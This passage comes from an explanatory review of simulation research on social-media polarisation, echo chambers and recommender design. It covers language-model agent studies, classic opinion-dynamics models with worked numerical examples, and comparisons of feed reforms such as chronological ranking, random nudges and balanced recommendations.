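As in the older models, opinions in these simulations can divide without a recommender, and a recommender can make the division worse. This agreement would be good evidence if language models reacted to posts as people do, but it is weak evidence if the prompt already contains the theory, or if the language model matches the setup to a known experiment and reproduces the textbook result.

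*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checks for both problems in 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name comes from the initials of six requirements. The table shows the share of simulations that met each one, excluding those whose papers gave too little information to judge.

| Requirement | What it asks for | All simulations | 35 on polarisation, echo chambers and cocoons |
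|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do, not to a summary by the researcher | 93% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 84% | 95% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 47% | 46% |
| Unawareness | Language models can't work out the aim from the instructions | 38% | 46% |
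| Realism | The researcher compares results with human data, not only with a theoretical model | 36% | 58% |

Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six criteria. To test unawareness, the researchers gave six current language models the instructions for each simulation and asked what it was for. On average, the models correctly identified the aim of 65% of the simulations and 63% of those on polarisation. In an earlier check of 39 papers using older models, the figure was 51%, so the problem may grow as models improve, although the two checks covered different sets of papers.

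The figure for minimal control is less certain, because language models judged that as well. Gemini-3.7 passed 73% of the simulations and GPT-5.6 passed 28%. On average, the models agreed moderately with human judges, and they tended to object to personality descriptions that people considered legitimate.

The researchers also re-ran five published simulations. One, a study of fake news by Liu and others (2024, not the MOSAIC team), had told its agents that people show confirmation bias and that they should too. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. In the second, agents were told who their friends and enemies were, and 61% of groups of three ended up in the patterns that a classic theory predicts. When the agents had to infer these relationships from conversation, 34% did. In the third, rumours became distorted faster once the prompt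 stopped asking for accuracy. In the fourth, agents followed the majority less when they had to hear its views in discussion. The fifth result, that a few agents collect most of the ties as a network grows, held under the stricter design.

The prompt that Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used raises the same question. It tells readers that a post they agree with can make them more extreme, that a convincing one can win them over, and that a strongly opposing or dismissive one can make them "move further away". The 27% to 40% of readers who moved away had therefore been told that people sometimes do. The researchers present these reactions as options, and the prompt adds that one post usually changes little. They also say that how well such simulations reflect human behaviour remains an open question, and they list their agents' lack of memory of earlier posts as a limitation.

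Every condition in the study used the same prompt, so the wording alone can't explain why polarisation was higher with recommendations. But the wording may determine the direction of the effect. Extra posts push agents apart if most posts harden opinions, but bring them together if most posts persuade, as extra ties across a divide do when agents simply average their opinions. Testing this would require repeating the comparison without the prompt's lines on reinforcement and pushback.

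The requirements allow some built-in behaviour. A researcher studying how confirmation bias affects a network may build the bias into the agents, as Lefebvre and colleagues did with their formula. The objection applies when the researcher then reports the bias, or its direct result, as emergent.

### Predicting an effect without reproducing it

Even a neutral prompt may not be enough. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 30 classic experiments on people. It first described each experiment to the model and asked which way the effect would go. It then had the model play the participants, changed the one factor varied in the original experiment, and measured the effect in the agents' behaviour.

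The score is the share of runs that match the direction of the effect in the human experiment, minus the share that reverse it. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it predicted effects and 0.453 when it simulated them. In the simulations, 66% of its runs matched the human result, 21% reversed it and the rest showed no effect. The other seven models also did worse at simulating than at predicting, with simulation scores from 0.14 to 0.31.

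The gap matters most for experiments on networks, communication and collective intelligence, the group closest to filter-bubble research. In this group, the models averaged 0.596 on prediction and 0.011 on simulation, so their simulations reversed the human result about as often as they matched it. The group contains only seven experiments, but simulating a change to a feed similarly depends on how agents act on what they see and how others respond.

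Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why errors can build up along this chain. Agents may hold the same beliefs as people but act on them differently, or they may take each action as often as people do but respond differently to others. Suppose two participants each pick 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first always repeats its choice. If the second can see that choice, a human copies it and a language model picks the opposite. Each participant, whether human or simulated, still picks 1 half the time, so a check on individual behaviour would find no difference. But letting the second participant see the first's choice raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 100% among humans and lowers it from 50% to 0% in the simulation.

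Their data fit this account. The simulations matched the human result less often when there were more steps between the change and the outcome. Zheng and colleagues coded the number of steps by hand and couldn't observe the intermediate stages, so this evidence is indirect. Their benchmark also takes the direction of each effect from a single classic study, and that direction may differ in other populations.

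Adding more agents, adding background information or giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction of the result didn't significantly change its score. Rewording the general instruction about the agents' role did, with scores ranging from 0.22 to 0.593 across five paraphrases with roughly the same meaning. A difference as small as 0.05 in polarisation between two feeds could easily depend on phrasing, so researchers should repeat such comparisons with several versions of the prompt.

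### Training agents on real users

Another remedy is to calibrate agents on human data. In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the actions of real Twitter users. They trained it first to reproduce what a user with a given profile had done in response to an event, and then to prefer the real response to alternatives written by an untrained model. The trained agents chose the same type of action as the real user 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the same model with prompts alone and 36% for random choice. The gain over prompts alone is modest, given how much the results varied.

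The agents then received news about abortion from the summer of 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Their positions on anti-abortion laws moved further apart as the news arrived, and further still with a recommender. Huang and colleagues count how average opinion changed over time as support for the simulation because it matched what they expected. They didn't compare it with polls, and their Twitter data came from 2020.

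Huang and colleagues also let a program learn what to recommend, rewarding it when agents with opposing positions engaged with each other without toxic language. Such exchanges rose from 4% to 56% of all interactions, and toxicity fell by about 30%. The standard deviation of positions barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so polarisation didn't fall, although they describe it as reduced. The average position moved from almost neutral (0.01) to 0.38 in favour of anti-abortion laws. A platform that judged this recommender only by its reward would miss this shift. A simpler learning method reduced the standard deviation to 0.34 but made toxicity worse.

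Training agents on individual actions addresses only part of the problem that Zheng and colleagues describe, because agents can match what each person does and still respond wrongly to one another. Calibration would also have to cover how people react to each other's posts over several rounds. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends comparing collective results with human data, avoiding direct questions that reveal the study's aim, and possibly using language models trained only on old texts, which can't describe later social experiments. Such models might recognise fewer experiments, but they would know nothing of social media or today's politics.

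## When does exposure to opposing views reduce polarisation?

In an agent-based model, whether exposure to opposing posts reduces polarisation depends on how agents respond to disagreement. Many plans for bursting filter bubbles assume that exposure moves people closer to the other side. The language-model agents who moved further away after reading an opposing post had been told in their prompts that people sometimes do this. A modeller who uses formulas also decides, when writing the update rule, whether agents can move away.

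### One meeting under three rules

Suppose two agents hold opinions of -0.4 and +0.4, and any agent that moves shifts by a quarter of the distance between them. They start 0.8 apart, so the first step is 0.2. The table shows the effect of three meetings.

| Rule | First meeting | Second meeting | Third meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attraction | -0.2, +0.2 | -0.1, +0.1 | -0.05, +0.05 |
| Confidence bound of 0.5 | -0.4, +0.4 | -0.4, +0.4 | -0.4, +0.4 |
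| Repulsion beyond 0.5 | -0.6, +0.6 | -0.9, +0.9 | -1, +1 |

A personalised feed that prevents contact between the two agents leaves their opinions at -0.4 and +0.4 under every rule. Under plain attraction, it preserves a disagreement that contact would have ended. Under the confidence bound, it changes nothing for this pair, although agents with opinions in between could still bring them together. Under repulsive influence, it stops them from driving each other to the extremes, so personalisation can lower polarisation compared with a more diverse feed.

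The same reversal occurs in whole populations. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), more diverse exposure reduces fragmentation when influence is attractive and increases polarisation when repulsion dominates.

### What decides the effect of personalisation

In *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, Keijzer and Mäs (2022) argue that the effect of personalisation depends on how individuals respond to what they read, how messages pass between neighbours, and how the whole network is connected. They think it is too early either to blame personalisation for polarisation or to dismiss the idea.

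People can become more extreme by talking to those who agree with them, a process called reinforcement. *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) uses it to explain polarisation without assuming repulsion, in which people move away from views they oppose. Agents in the model exchange arguments. As a simplified illustration, suppose an agent remembers three arguments for a policy and two against, and its opinion is the balance, (3 - 2)/5 = 0.2. A new argument in favour from a like-minded contact moves the agent to (4 - 2)/6 = 0.33, whereas a new argument against from an opponent would have moved it to (3 - 3)/6 = 0.

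In reinforcement models, personalisation increases polarisation because each side hears mostly its own arguments. Agents in Lefebvre and colleagues' model, who learn more from confirming news, also become more extreme in a filter bubble. In repulsion models, personalisation reduces polarisation because agents at the extremes mostly meet slightly more moderate agents, who gradually pull them inwards.

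A social media post reaches many people at once, whereas in most older models only two agents talk at a time. Keijzer and Mäs compared these two kinds of communication in Axelrod's 1997 model of culture, where each agent has a list of traits and copies a neighbour's trait with a probability equal to the share of traits they have in common. Each of their 100 agents had eight neighbours and five features, such as tastes or beliefs, with 15 possible traits per feature. They represented personalisation by making influence depend more steeply on similarity. At a personalisation strength of 2, for example, an agent's chance of copying a neighbour falls from 20% to 8% if they share one trait in five, and rises from 80% to 92% if they share four.

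Neighbours ended up disagreeing more when agents broadcast to everyone than when they messaged one contact at a time. Personalisation widened this difference until nearly everyone had split into separate groups under either form of communication. A broadcast pulls several contacts the same way at once, so they lose common ground with anyone outside the group. If only one contact hears the message, the others can pull that one back. Reposting to all one's friends also produced closed groups in the triple-filter-bubble model, though it merged two camps in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples.

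Keijzer and Mäs studied clustering across the whole network. They placed 120 agents in a ring with ten contacts each and rewired some ties at random to reduce clustering. Under bounded confidence, agents were influenced only by contacts whose opinions were close enough to their own, and a narrower bound represented stronger personalisation. More clustering produced more opinion groups, especially when the bound was narrow, because a tie within a group can't connect it to anyone new. Similarly, Chueca Del Cerro found that filtered news and a like-minded network had a much larger effect together than either had alone.

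A narrow bound is an odd way to represent an algorithm, though. It describes what agents ignore, so the simulation treats a filter that hides opposing views and a reader who rejects them as the same thing. The result also covers only how many groups form, not how extreme they become.

Keijzer and Mäs warn that uncertainty about these features lets interested parties choose the theory that suits them. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that showing people an opposing article could "deepen polarization by framing other perspectives as foreign". This is the repulsion hypothesis, and he might be right. Keijzer and Mäs propose that platforms run simulated crash tests on new algorithms before release, using models fitted to data.

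### Tolerance and exposure

Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, separated how often people with different views meet from how they react. Their 100 agents have opinions between 0 and 1, which start in a bell shape around 0.5. In each step, the program picks two agents at random, and they interact with probability

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d/E}$$

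where $d$ is the distance between their opinions and $E$ is exposure. If the distance is within the tolerance $T$, the first agent moves a quarter of the way towards the other. If it is larger, the agent moves away by a quarter of the distance. With a tolerance of 0.15, an agent at 0.4 moves to 0.425 after meeting one at 0.5, and to 0.475 after meeting one at 0.1.

Axelrod and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of opinions. With exposure at 0.1, a tolerance of 0.15 or less split the population into two extreme camps, and a tolerance of 0.55 or more brought everyone to one opinion. Between these tolerances, a moderate majority formed with a small group at each extreme. At a tolerance of 0.35, about 90 agents stayed moderate throughout the run. At 0.25, the majority began with about 80 agents and slowly shrank until everyone was at one extreme or the other.

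The model's rules explain why such a small difference in tolerance matters. An extremist at 0 pushes a moderate from 0.5 to 0.625, and a second push takes it to 0.78, which is 0.28 away from the other moderates. At a tolerance of 0.35, the others still attract it and can bring it back, but at 0.25 they repel it too.

More exposure makes these pushes more frequent. At a tolerance of 0.3, an exposure of 0.15 or more led quickly to extreme camps, while at 0.1 or less the moderate majority survived. Raising exposure from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the chance that a moderate at 0.5 interacts with an extremist it has met, from 3% to 10%. For most tolerance values, however, the outcome depended on tolerance and hardly at all on exposure.

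Small groups of extremists at each end sometimes limited polarisation. With a tolerance of 0.35, they repelled moderates from both sides, which kept the majority near the centre with varied opinions. Even a weak attachment to one's starting opinion also limited polarisation. Axelrod and colleagues interpret this attachment as economic self-interest and represent it as a small chance that an agent moves back towards its starting opinion instead of meeting anyone. A 1% chance roughly halved polarisation in a population that otherwise went to the extremes, and a chance of 4% or more kept polarisation near its starting level. They consider this perhaps their most promising result. By contrast, a shock that moved everyone in the same direction, such as a war or a pandemic, prevented polarisation only if it came before the extreme groups had formed or was very large.

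Axelrod and colleagues acknowledge that tolerance never changes in their model. The model therefore leaves out the main reason for wanting contact, which is that meeting opponents might make people more tolerant. Their advice to limit contact applies to a "stubbornly intolerant" population and would not apply if contact raised tolerance quickly enough.

### Users and outlets that avoid conflict

In *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media*, Coscia and Rossi (2022) used an agent-based model to test whether avoiding hostile contact reduces polarisation. The model has 942 users and 800 news outlets, whose opinions run from -1 to +1 and start mostly near 0.

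1. Every outlet publishes an item that expresses its position, and its followers see it.
2. A user reshares items very close to its own opinion and flags those beyond its tolerance.
3. Users move towards friends and items within their tolerance and away from the rest.
4. An outlet adopts its audience's average opinion if that would reduce the number of flags by enough.
5. Users drop friends and outlets beyond their tolerance. They find new friends who follow the same outlets, and new outlets with similar opinions.

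For a user with opinion $x_i$ and $n$ friends, the third step adds

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}\Big[\sum_{\text{near}} (x_j - x_i) + \sum_{\text{far}} (x_i - x_j)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the user's volatility, or readiness to change its mind. Suppose a user at 0.1 has friends at 0.2, 0.3 and -0.5, with a tolerance of 0.3 and a volatility of 0.5. The two near friends contribute 0.1 and 0.2, and the distant one contributes 0.6, so the user moves by 0.15 to 0.25. One opponent has twice the effect of two friends. News items act by the same formula.

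When tolerance was low, at 0.1, more resharing produced larger groups at both extremes, because people saw more items from distant sources, which pushed them away. When tolerance was higher, this extra exposure drew moderates closer together around 0. High volatility eliminated the moderates when tolerance was low but sped up agreement when it was high. The outlets' resistance to flags made little difference to how polarised users became.

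Dropping opponents didn't protect users in this model. A user drops a friend at the end of the round, after the push has taken effect, and other friends can still reshare items from outlets the user has never followed. After dropping a friend, the user looks for a new one who follows the same news.

Coscia and Rossi compared the distribution of simulated users' opinions with that of Twitter users who posted about abortion. Across 256 parameter combinations, the correlation with the data ranged from -0.49 to 0.72. The best matches had low tolerance, high volatility and frequent resharing. The match is limited support for repulsion, because the model of Sasahara and colleagues also reproduced a two-peaked distribution on Twitter using only attraction and unfollowing.

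### When a little more contact makes things worse

Greater tolerance doesn't always reduce polarisation proportionally. In *When Intuition Fails*, Liu, Mäs and colleagues (2023) modelled ten agents in a ring with nine permanently friendly ties and one permanently hostile one. Opinions run from 0 to 1. Friends' opinions move closer together if they differ by no more than a trust threshold, and foes' opinions move further apart if they differ by more than 0.5.

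Liu and colleagues modelled a ring of agents that included two foes. With a trust threshold of 0.15, the ring settled into three groups with no repulsion between them. Raising the threshold to 0.3 drove the population to opposite extremes. One foe now trusted its friendly neighbour enough to join that neighbour's group, which moved it further from the other foe, and the two began to repel each other. Both then pulled their friends towards the extremes. At 0.5, friends trusted each other despite their different opinions, and everyone agreed. The researchers repeated the test at 0.3 with 500 random sets of starting opinions, and 45% of runs ended in complete polarisation, while fewer than 5% ended in consensus.

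Polarisation was lowest with an intermediate number of friendly ties. With the threshold at 0.3, the ring polarised when agents had two contacts each and reached consensus when they had four. With six it split again, because most of the effective new ties were within each half of the ring, and each half converged on its own opinion before the two could influence each other. Liu and colleagues designed this small example to produce surprising results. They say the effects occur only for some parameter values, so an intermediate number of ties isn't a general recommendation.

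Hostile ties matter in larger groups too. In the two-camp model of *Opinion Evolution in Divided Community* (Weron and Szwabiński, 2022), polarisation required a critical number of negative ties between the camps. Data on real networks may not show how many such ties there are. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark criticise earlier studies of echo chambers for not distinguishing positive interactions from negative ones. In such a study, a user who constantly argues with the other side can look well connected to it.

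### How often do people move away?

Laboratory evidence for repulsion is weak. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) measured 89 students' opinions on a range of issues before and after showing them other people's opinions. On average, the students moved towards the other person's opinion, and they moved further when the disagreement was larger. The fitted equation predicts that a student 50 points away on a 100-point scale would move about 10 points closer, and one 80 points away about 17.

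In a second experiment, with 100 students, Takács and colleagues tried to make participants dislike their partners, for example by revealing that a partner had behaved selfishly in a game. Participants moved away from their partner's opinion in 8.7% of cases, compared with 7.4% without the manipulation, which is not a discernible difference. But the average liking score fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of real hostility. The students also didn't know which party or group their partner belonged to.

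Takács and colleagues explain why some earlier experiments appeared to show repulsion. Participants who see both an opponent's view and a more extreme view from their own group may become more extreme because they are drawn towards their own group's view. In long field experiments, researchers may also mistake a general trend in opinion for an effect of the messages.

These results don't fully support plain attraction either. In the second experiment, further influence from the same person had a much smaller effect, whereas most models give every meeting the same weight. If influence fades quickly enough, disagreement can last, as in Hegselmann and Krause's two-agent example.

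In *Polarization on Social Media* (2024), Keijzer, Mäs and Flache estimated how far apart opinions must be for attraction to turn into repulsion. They recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook and showed them posts about development aid and tax deals for multinationals. Influence weakened with distance and was estimated to reverse at about 80% of the length of the opinion scale, or 73% when they measured opinions again a week later, but the evidence for any reversal was weak. In a second study, 272 people read short arguments by participants in the first, and their opinions changed no more than those of a control group.

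With these estimates, the agents at -0.4 and +0.4 attract each other, because they are only 40% of the scale apart. Each would move a little under 0.1 towards the other, about half as far as in the plain attraction example. When the researchers ran a simulation of 50 agents 10,000 times with these estimates, letting agents hear from a wider part of the population reduced polarisation, and repulsion was too rare to matter. In an earlier version, where they chose the thresholds freely, low thresholds and wide exposure had pushed the population to the two extremes.

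Models in which contact increases polarisation assume much less tolerance. Repulsion begins when opinions differ by 25% of the scale in Axelrod and colleagues' default setting, and by 5% in the setting that Coscia and Rossi matched to Twitter. Coscia and Rossi use one threshold for flagging, unfriending and repulsion, so their low estimate may reflect how readily people unfriend those they disagree with, rather than how readily their opinions move further apart.

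The Dutch estimate also has limits, because the researchers avoided the most divisive topics, most participants were highly educated, and each saw only one argument per topic rather than months of disagreement. The experiment that paid American Twitter users to follow opposing accounts gives more reason to expect repulsion, at least among Republicans. How an argument is worded may also matter. In the first Dutch study, people on the right moved away from arguments about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, even when they already agreed with the position. Arguments that appealed to their own values moved them closer to the position, however far from it they started. This difference had disappeared a week later.

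## Which changes to feeds and recommendations reduce polarisation in simulations?

In simulations, the feed changes that do most to stop opinions from splitting keep or add a few connections between opposing camps. They work because agents in those models move towards almost anyone they hear from, but a platform can't choose how its users respond to disagreement. When language-model agents decided what to repost and whom to follow, changes to the feed had modest effects, and some eased one problem while making another worse.

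### A platform that hides disagreement

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models a platform that tries to show people only what they will agree with. It adds a "network administrator" to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each user stays partly attached to a fixed view of their own. The users first settle on their opinions. The administrator then changes the weights of the ties, which represent how much two users see of each other, to minimise disagreement. Disagreement on a tie is its weight times the squared gap between the two users' opinions. The users settle again, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes.

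Two agents are enough to see how this backfires. One has a fixed view of +1 and the other of -1, and a tie of weight $w$ joins them. Each averages its own fixed view, which counts once, with the other's current opinion, which counts $w$ times:

$$z_1 = \frac{1 + w z_2}{1 + w}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{-1 + w z_1}{1 + w}$$

Their opinions settle at plus and minus $1/(1+2w)$. The table starts from $w = 1$ and shows what happens if the platform cuts this weight.

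| Tie weight | Disagreement just after the cut | Settled opinions | Settled disagreement | Variance of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut) | 0.44 | ±0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | ±0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | ±0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | ±0.71 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Halving the weight halves disagreement at first, because the agents' opinions haven't changed yet. With less contact, though, each agent drifts back towards its fixed view, and disagreement ends up higher than before the cut. The platform has to cut the weight below 0.25 to reduce disagreement in the long run. At 0.2, disagreement falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41, but the variance of opinions rises to more than four times its original level.

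The full model doesn't let the administrator simply cut ties. Each user's total weight must stay the same, because a platform doesn't want people to spend less time on it, so the administrator has to move weight from opponents to friends. In a large network of two opposed camps, the extra weight among friends makes almost no difference. Chitra and Musco proved that the variance of opinions depends on $k$, the average number of ties a user has to the other camp, and is roughly

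$$\frac{1}{(1+2k)^2}$$

When each user has ten ties to the other camp, the variance of opinions is 0.002 and users look almost unanimous. With five ties it is 0.008, and with one it is 0.11, about 49 times as high as with ten. The researchers call this near-unanimity a "fragile consensus" because a platform can break it by removing a small share of everyone's ties.

They also ran the model on two real networks, one of 556 Reddit users who had posted in the politics forum and one of 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi elections. They estimated users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts, then worked backwards through the model to find each user's fixed view. When the administrator could change the tie weights by up to half, polarisation rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter. Disagreement also rose on Reddit, unless the administrator could change the weights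 by 70% or more.

The variance can't exceed 1 on this scale, so a 700-fold rise means it began below 0.0015. The Reddit users therefore started out close to complete agreement, at least as the model reconstructs them.

Chitra and Musco made a small correction, adding a penalty on the squared tie weights to the quantity that the administrator minimises. For a fixed total weight, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, so the penalty discourages the administrator from concentrating a user's attention on a few people. Suppose a user divides a total weight of 2 between one friend who agrees completely and another whose opinion is 0.5 away. Without the penalty, an unrestricted administrator would give all the weight to the first friend. With the penalty at the strength that Chitra and Musco used, and leaving the friends' other ties aside, it would give them 1.16 and 0.84. With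 the penalty, polarisation on the Reddit and Twitter networks rose by at most 4%, however much the administrator could change, and disagreement rose by at most 5%.

This prevents harm from the recommender but doesn't bring polarisation below its starting level. It is also uncertain how much engagement the platform would lose, because the model uses agreement as a stand-in for engagement. If people react more to posts that anger them, a platform that wants reactions has less reason to separate the camps. Under repulsive influence, cutting the tie would even have lowered polarisation.

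### Posts just inside the bound

Under bounded confidence, a post from the other camp has no effect on a reader, so adding ties between distant camps achieves nothing. A recommender could instead choose posts as far from the user's opinion as the user will tolerate. *The Bubble Machine* (Fuckner, Bašić and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for trying out such ideas, an interactive version of the triple-filter-bubble model with a working collaborative filter. The person running it can change the agents' latitude of acceptance, their friendships and the recommender, and watch the effects on a map of opinions.

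The team added a new measure, the distance between an agent's original and final opinions. They observed that changing the recommender slightly, to show items within the user's latitude of acceptance, could make content more varied. They give no figures, and varied content isn't the same as less polarised opinions.

Under the triple-filter rules, this method could move an agent a long way. An agent with a full memory of 20 items takes their average position. If a new item 0.29 away replaces one at that average, the agent moves by 0.29/20, or about 0.015. It would have ignored an item 0.31 away, because its latitude is 0.3. The latitude moves with the agent, so the recommender can place each new item a little further out. About 55 such items in a row would take an agent from -0.4 to +0.4, even though at the start it would have rejected any item at +0.4.

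Friends' reposts would slow this down by replacing the recommended items in the agent's memory. A more serious objection is that the same steps could lead a moderate to an extreme just as easily. The platform would have to choose which opinion to steer each user toward, and most people would probably call that manipulation. It would also need to know each user's latitude, and an estimate that is slightly too high would make every recommendation useless.

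### Balancing the feed

A platform could show both sides of every topic to avoid choosing which opinion to steer users towards. *Balancing Information Perception with Yin-Yang* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step program that sits between an existing recommender and the user, so the platform doesn't have to change the recommender.

1. It groups the recommended messages by wording and topic.
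2. It picks the most important group, favouring large groups with varied sentiment.
3. Within each topic in that group, it tries to pair every message with one of opposite sentiment, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
4. Where a message has no partner, it finds a suitable one in a database and adds it to the list.

If the user rejects too many of the additions, the program moves on to another group. For a message with sentiment $o$, the ideal partner has sentiment

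$$f(o) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2o)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - \left(o - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

The ideal partner for a negative message at 0.2 is a positive one at 0.74, but for a negative message at 0.02 it is a positive one at only 0.63, so the most extreme messages get mild replies. The program also accepts partners within a range around the ideal. Wang and colleagues justify the width of this range by arguing that users with extreme preferences tolerate less.

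They report that the program made recommendations more diverse while respecting users' preferences, but this does not show whether anyone's opinion would change. Sentiment is also a poor guide to political position. An enthusiastic post about a border wall and an angry post about illegal crossings have opposite sentiments but take the same side, so a feed could count as diverse while showing only one party's views.

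Balanced recommendations may also fail if users distrust the other side. Donkers and Ziegler (2023), in *De-sounding echo chambers*, use simulations to study polarisation and question the common view that platforms simply seal people into separate information channels. A group may be closed because its members never see certain facts, or because they see them but dismiss the source. More varied recommendations can help the first kind of group, but only if its members are willing to believe what they read.

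The two-agent example shows how much trust matters if influence equals exposure multiplied by trust. With full trust, doubling exposure from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the variance of opinions from 0.51 to 0.31, a fall of 39%. If each agent trusts the other only a tenth as much, the same doubling cuts the variance from 0.92 to 0.86, a fall of 7%. Doubling the number of opposing posts on a platform would therefore do little for people who had learned to discount them.

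### Less personalisation and more varied friends

Instead of balancing topics one at a time, a platform could add posts chosen at random, regardless of a user's preferences. If a user's feed contains only one of five genres, its variety, measured by entropy, is 0, and the maximum for five genres is 1.61. Replacing a fifth of the feed with random picks raises entropy to 0.66, or 41% of the maximum, and puts 16% of the posts outside the favourite genre. Replacing half of the feed raises entropy to 1.23 but puts 40% of the posts outside that genre. The first random posts therefore add the most variety for each post outside the favourite genre.

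The other option is to change users' contacts. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* introduced a simulator called RecAgent and used it to study information cocoons. Its agents both receive recommendations and interact with one another, so a researcher can adjust the feed and the social network separately. The researchers found the agents' behaviour very similar to that of real people, but warn that they wrote the prompts carefully and that the same prompts may not work with other language models. An intervention that helps in RecAgent would need testing with a second model before anyone relied on it.

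A platform may be able to reduce polarisation without changing both its feed and users' contacts. In Chueca Del Cerro's model of Catalan identity, like-minded contacts and filtered news increased polarisation far more together than separately, and removing either one took away about three quarters of the extra polarisation. This could help platforms, which control feeds much more easily than friendships, but nobody has shown that the two combine in this way outside the simulation.

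### Random nudges and new links

*Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge (2021)* starts from an opinion model that produces echo chambers and adds a random nudge, which gives every agent occasional input from a randomly chosen part of the network. The nudge stopped echo chambers from forming and broke up existing ones.

A random sample works because it represents the whole population better than an agent's contacts do. Suppose two equal camps hold opinions of -0.8 and +0.8. The contacts of an agent at +0.8 mostly agree with it, but the average of 30 random users is about 0, give or take 0.15. An agent that moves towards this average therefore moves towards the centre. The platform doesn't need to know which side anyone is on, whereas schemes that place posts inside a user's bound or pair them by sentiment require it to classify users or posts.

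Very small nudges can reduce polarisation. In *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges (2022)*, the network split into two large clusters without a nudge. Even with a nudge probability of 0.01, the clusters disappeared and the network became well mixed. With small nudges, opinions formed a single peak and all three of the study's measures of polarisation fell.

The formula for fragile consensus suggests why a small change is enough. Two camps with fixed views of +1 and -1 and no ties between them have an opinion variance of 1. If each user gains one tie to the other camp, as influential as the user's own fixed view, the variance falls to 0.11. Four more ties each would lower it only to 0.008. In that model, the first few ties between the camps account for nearly all of the fall in variance, and the number of friends people have on their own side has no effect.

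This depends on agents being open to distant opinions. An agent at +0.8 with a confidence bound of 0.4 would ignore both the random average and every post from the other camp. A platform also can't show anyone an average, only individual posts, half of which would come from the user's own side. New links also require users to accept them, which is the weakness of the late-stage link suggestions proposed in *Segregation Before Polarization*.

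Random mixing can also lead people to agree on an extreme position, as everyone did in Dantas Franco and colleagues' model when they used random suggestions. In the tests of very small nudges, the researchers also counted how many runs ended in radicalisation at each nudge strength. Variance would not reveal a shift to a shared extreme, so anyone testing a nudge should report the average opinion as well as the spread.

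### Six changes to a simulated platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports the largest side-by-side comparison, which tested six reforms that other researchers had proposed on a minimal platform with 500 language-model agents. Each agent's age, income, party, religion and interests come from a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and a language model expands them into a biography.

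A run has 10,000 steps. In each step, the program picks a random agent, which may write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. The agent's timeline has five posts from accounts it follows and five popular posts from accounts it doesn't follow.

With no reforms, the platform developed three problems that researchers have also described on real ones.

- **Echo chambers.** The team used the E-I index, which is the number of ties between parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged -0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party.
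- **Concentrated attention.** The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient of inequality was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.
- **A "social media prism".** This is the sociologist Chris Bail's term for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

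The third is weak, because a correlation of 0.11 means that partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was only 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg then applied each reform in an extreme form, to find the most it could achieve. Reforms to the ranking changed only the five posts from accounts that the agent didn't follow. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column shows how often agents followed an account when they had the chance.

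| Reform | Followers of the most followed user | Reposts of the most reposted post | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | 74% |
| Chronological order | 56 | 57 | 70% |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | 74% |
| Boost posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | 77% |
| Boost bridging posts | 168 | 180 | 64% |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | 82% |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | 69% |

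Chronological order spread attention most evenly. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, because popularity no longer made posts more visible. But chronological order didn't reduce segregation by party, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and reach. The researchers suggest that extreme posts stand out more when no algorithm filters the rest.

Part of that increase may be arithmetic. A correlation measures the advantage of being partisan relative to the overall spread in follower numbers, and the chronological feed greatly reduced that spread. For example, if a one-standard-deviation increase in partisanship brings two extra followers, the correlation is 0.1 when follower numbers have a standard deviation of 20 and 0.25 when they have a standard deviation of 8, even though the advantage is two followers in both cases. To separate the two explanations,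 the researchers would need to report how many extra followers partisans had under each feed.

Favouring posts with few reposts had weaker effects than chronological order, though in the same direction, and did not measurably change segregation or the reach of partisans.

In this simulation, boosting posts from the other party changed almost nothing. Agents chose whom to engage with, and they kept engaging with like-minded posts even when they saw more opposing ones. By contrast, the models in which a few links between opposing camps bring them together assume that people listen to whoever they see.

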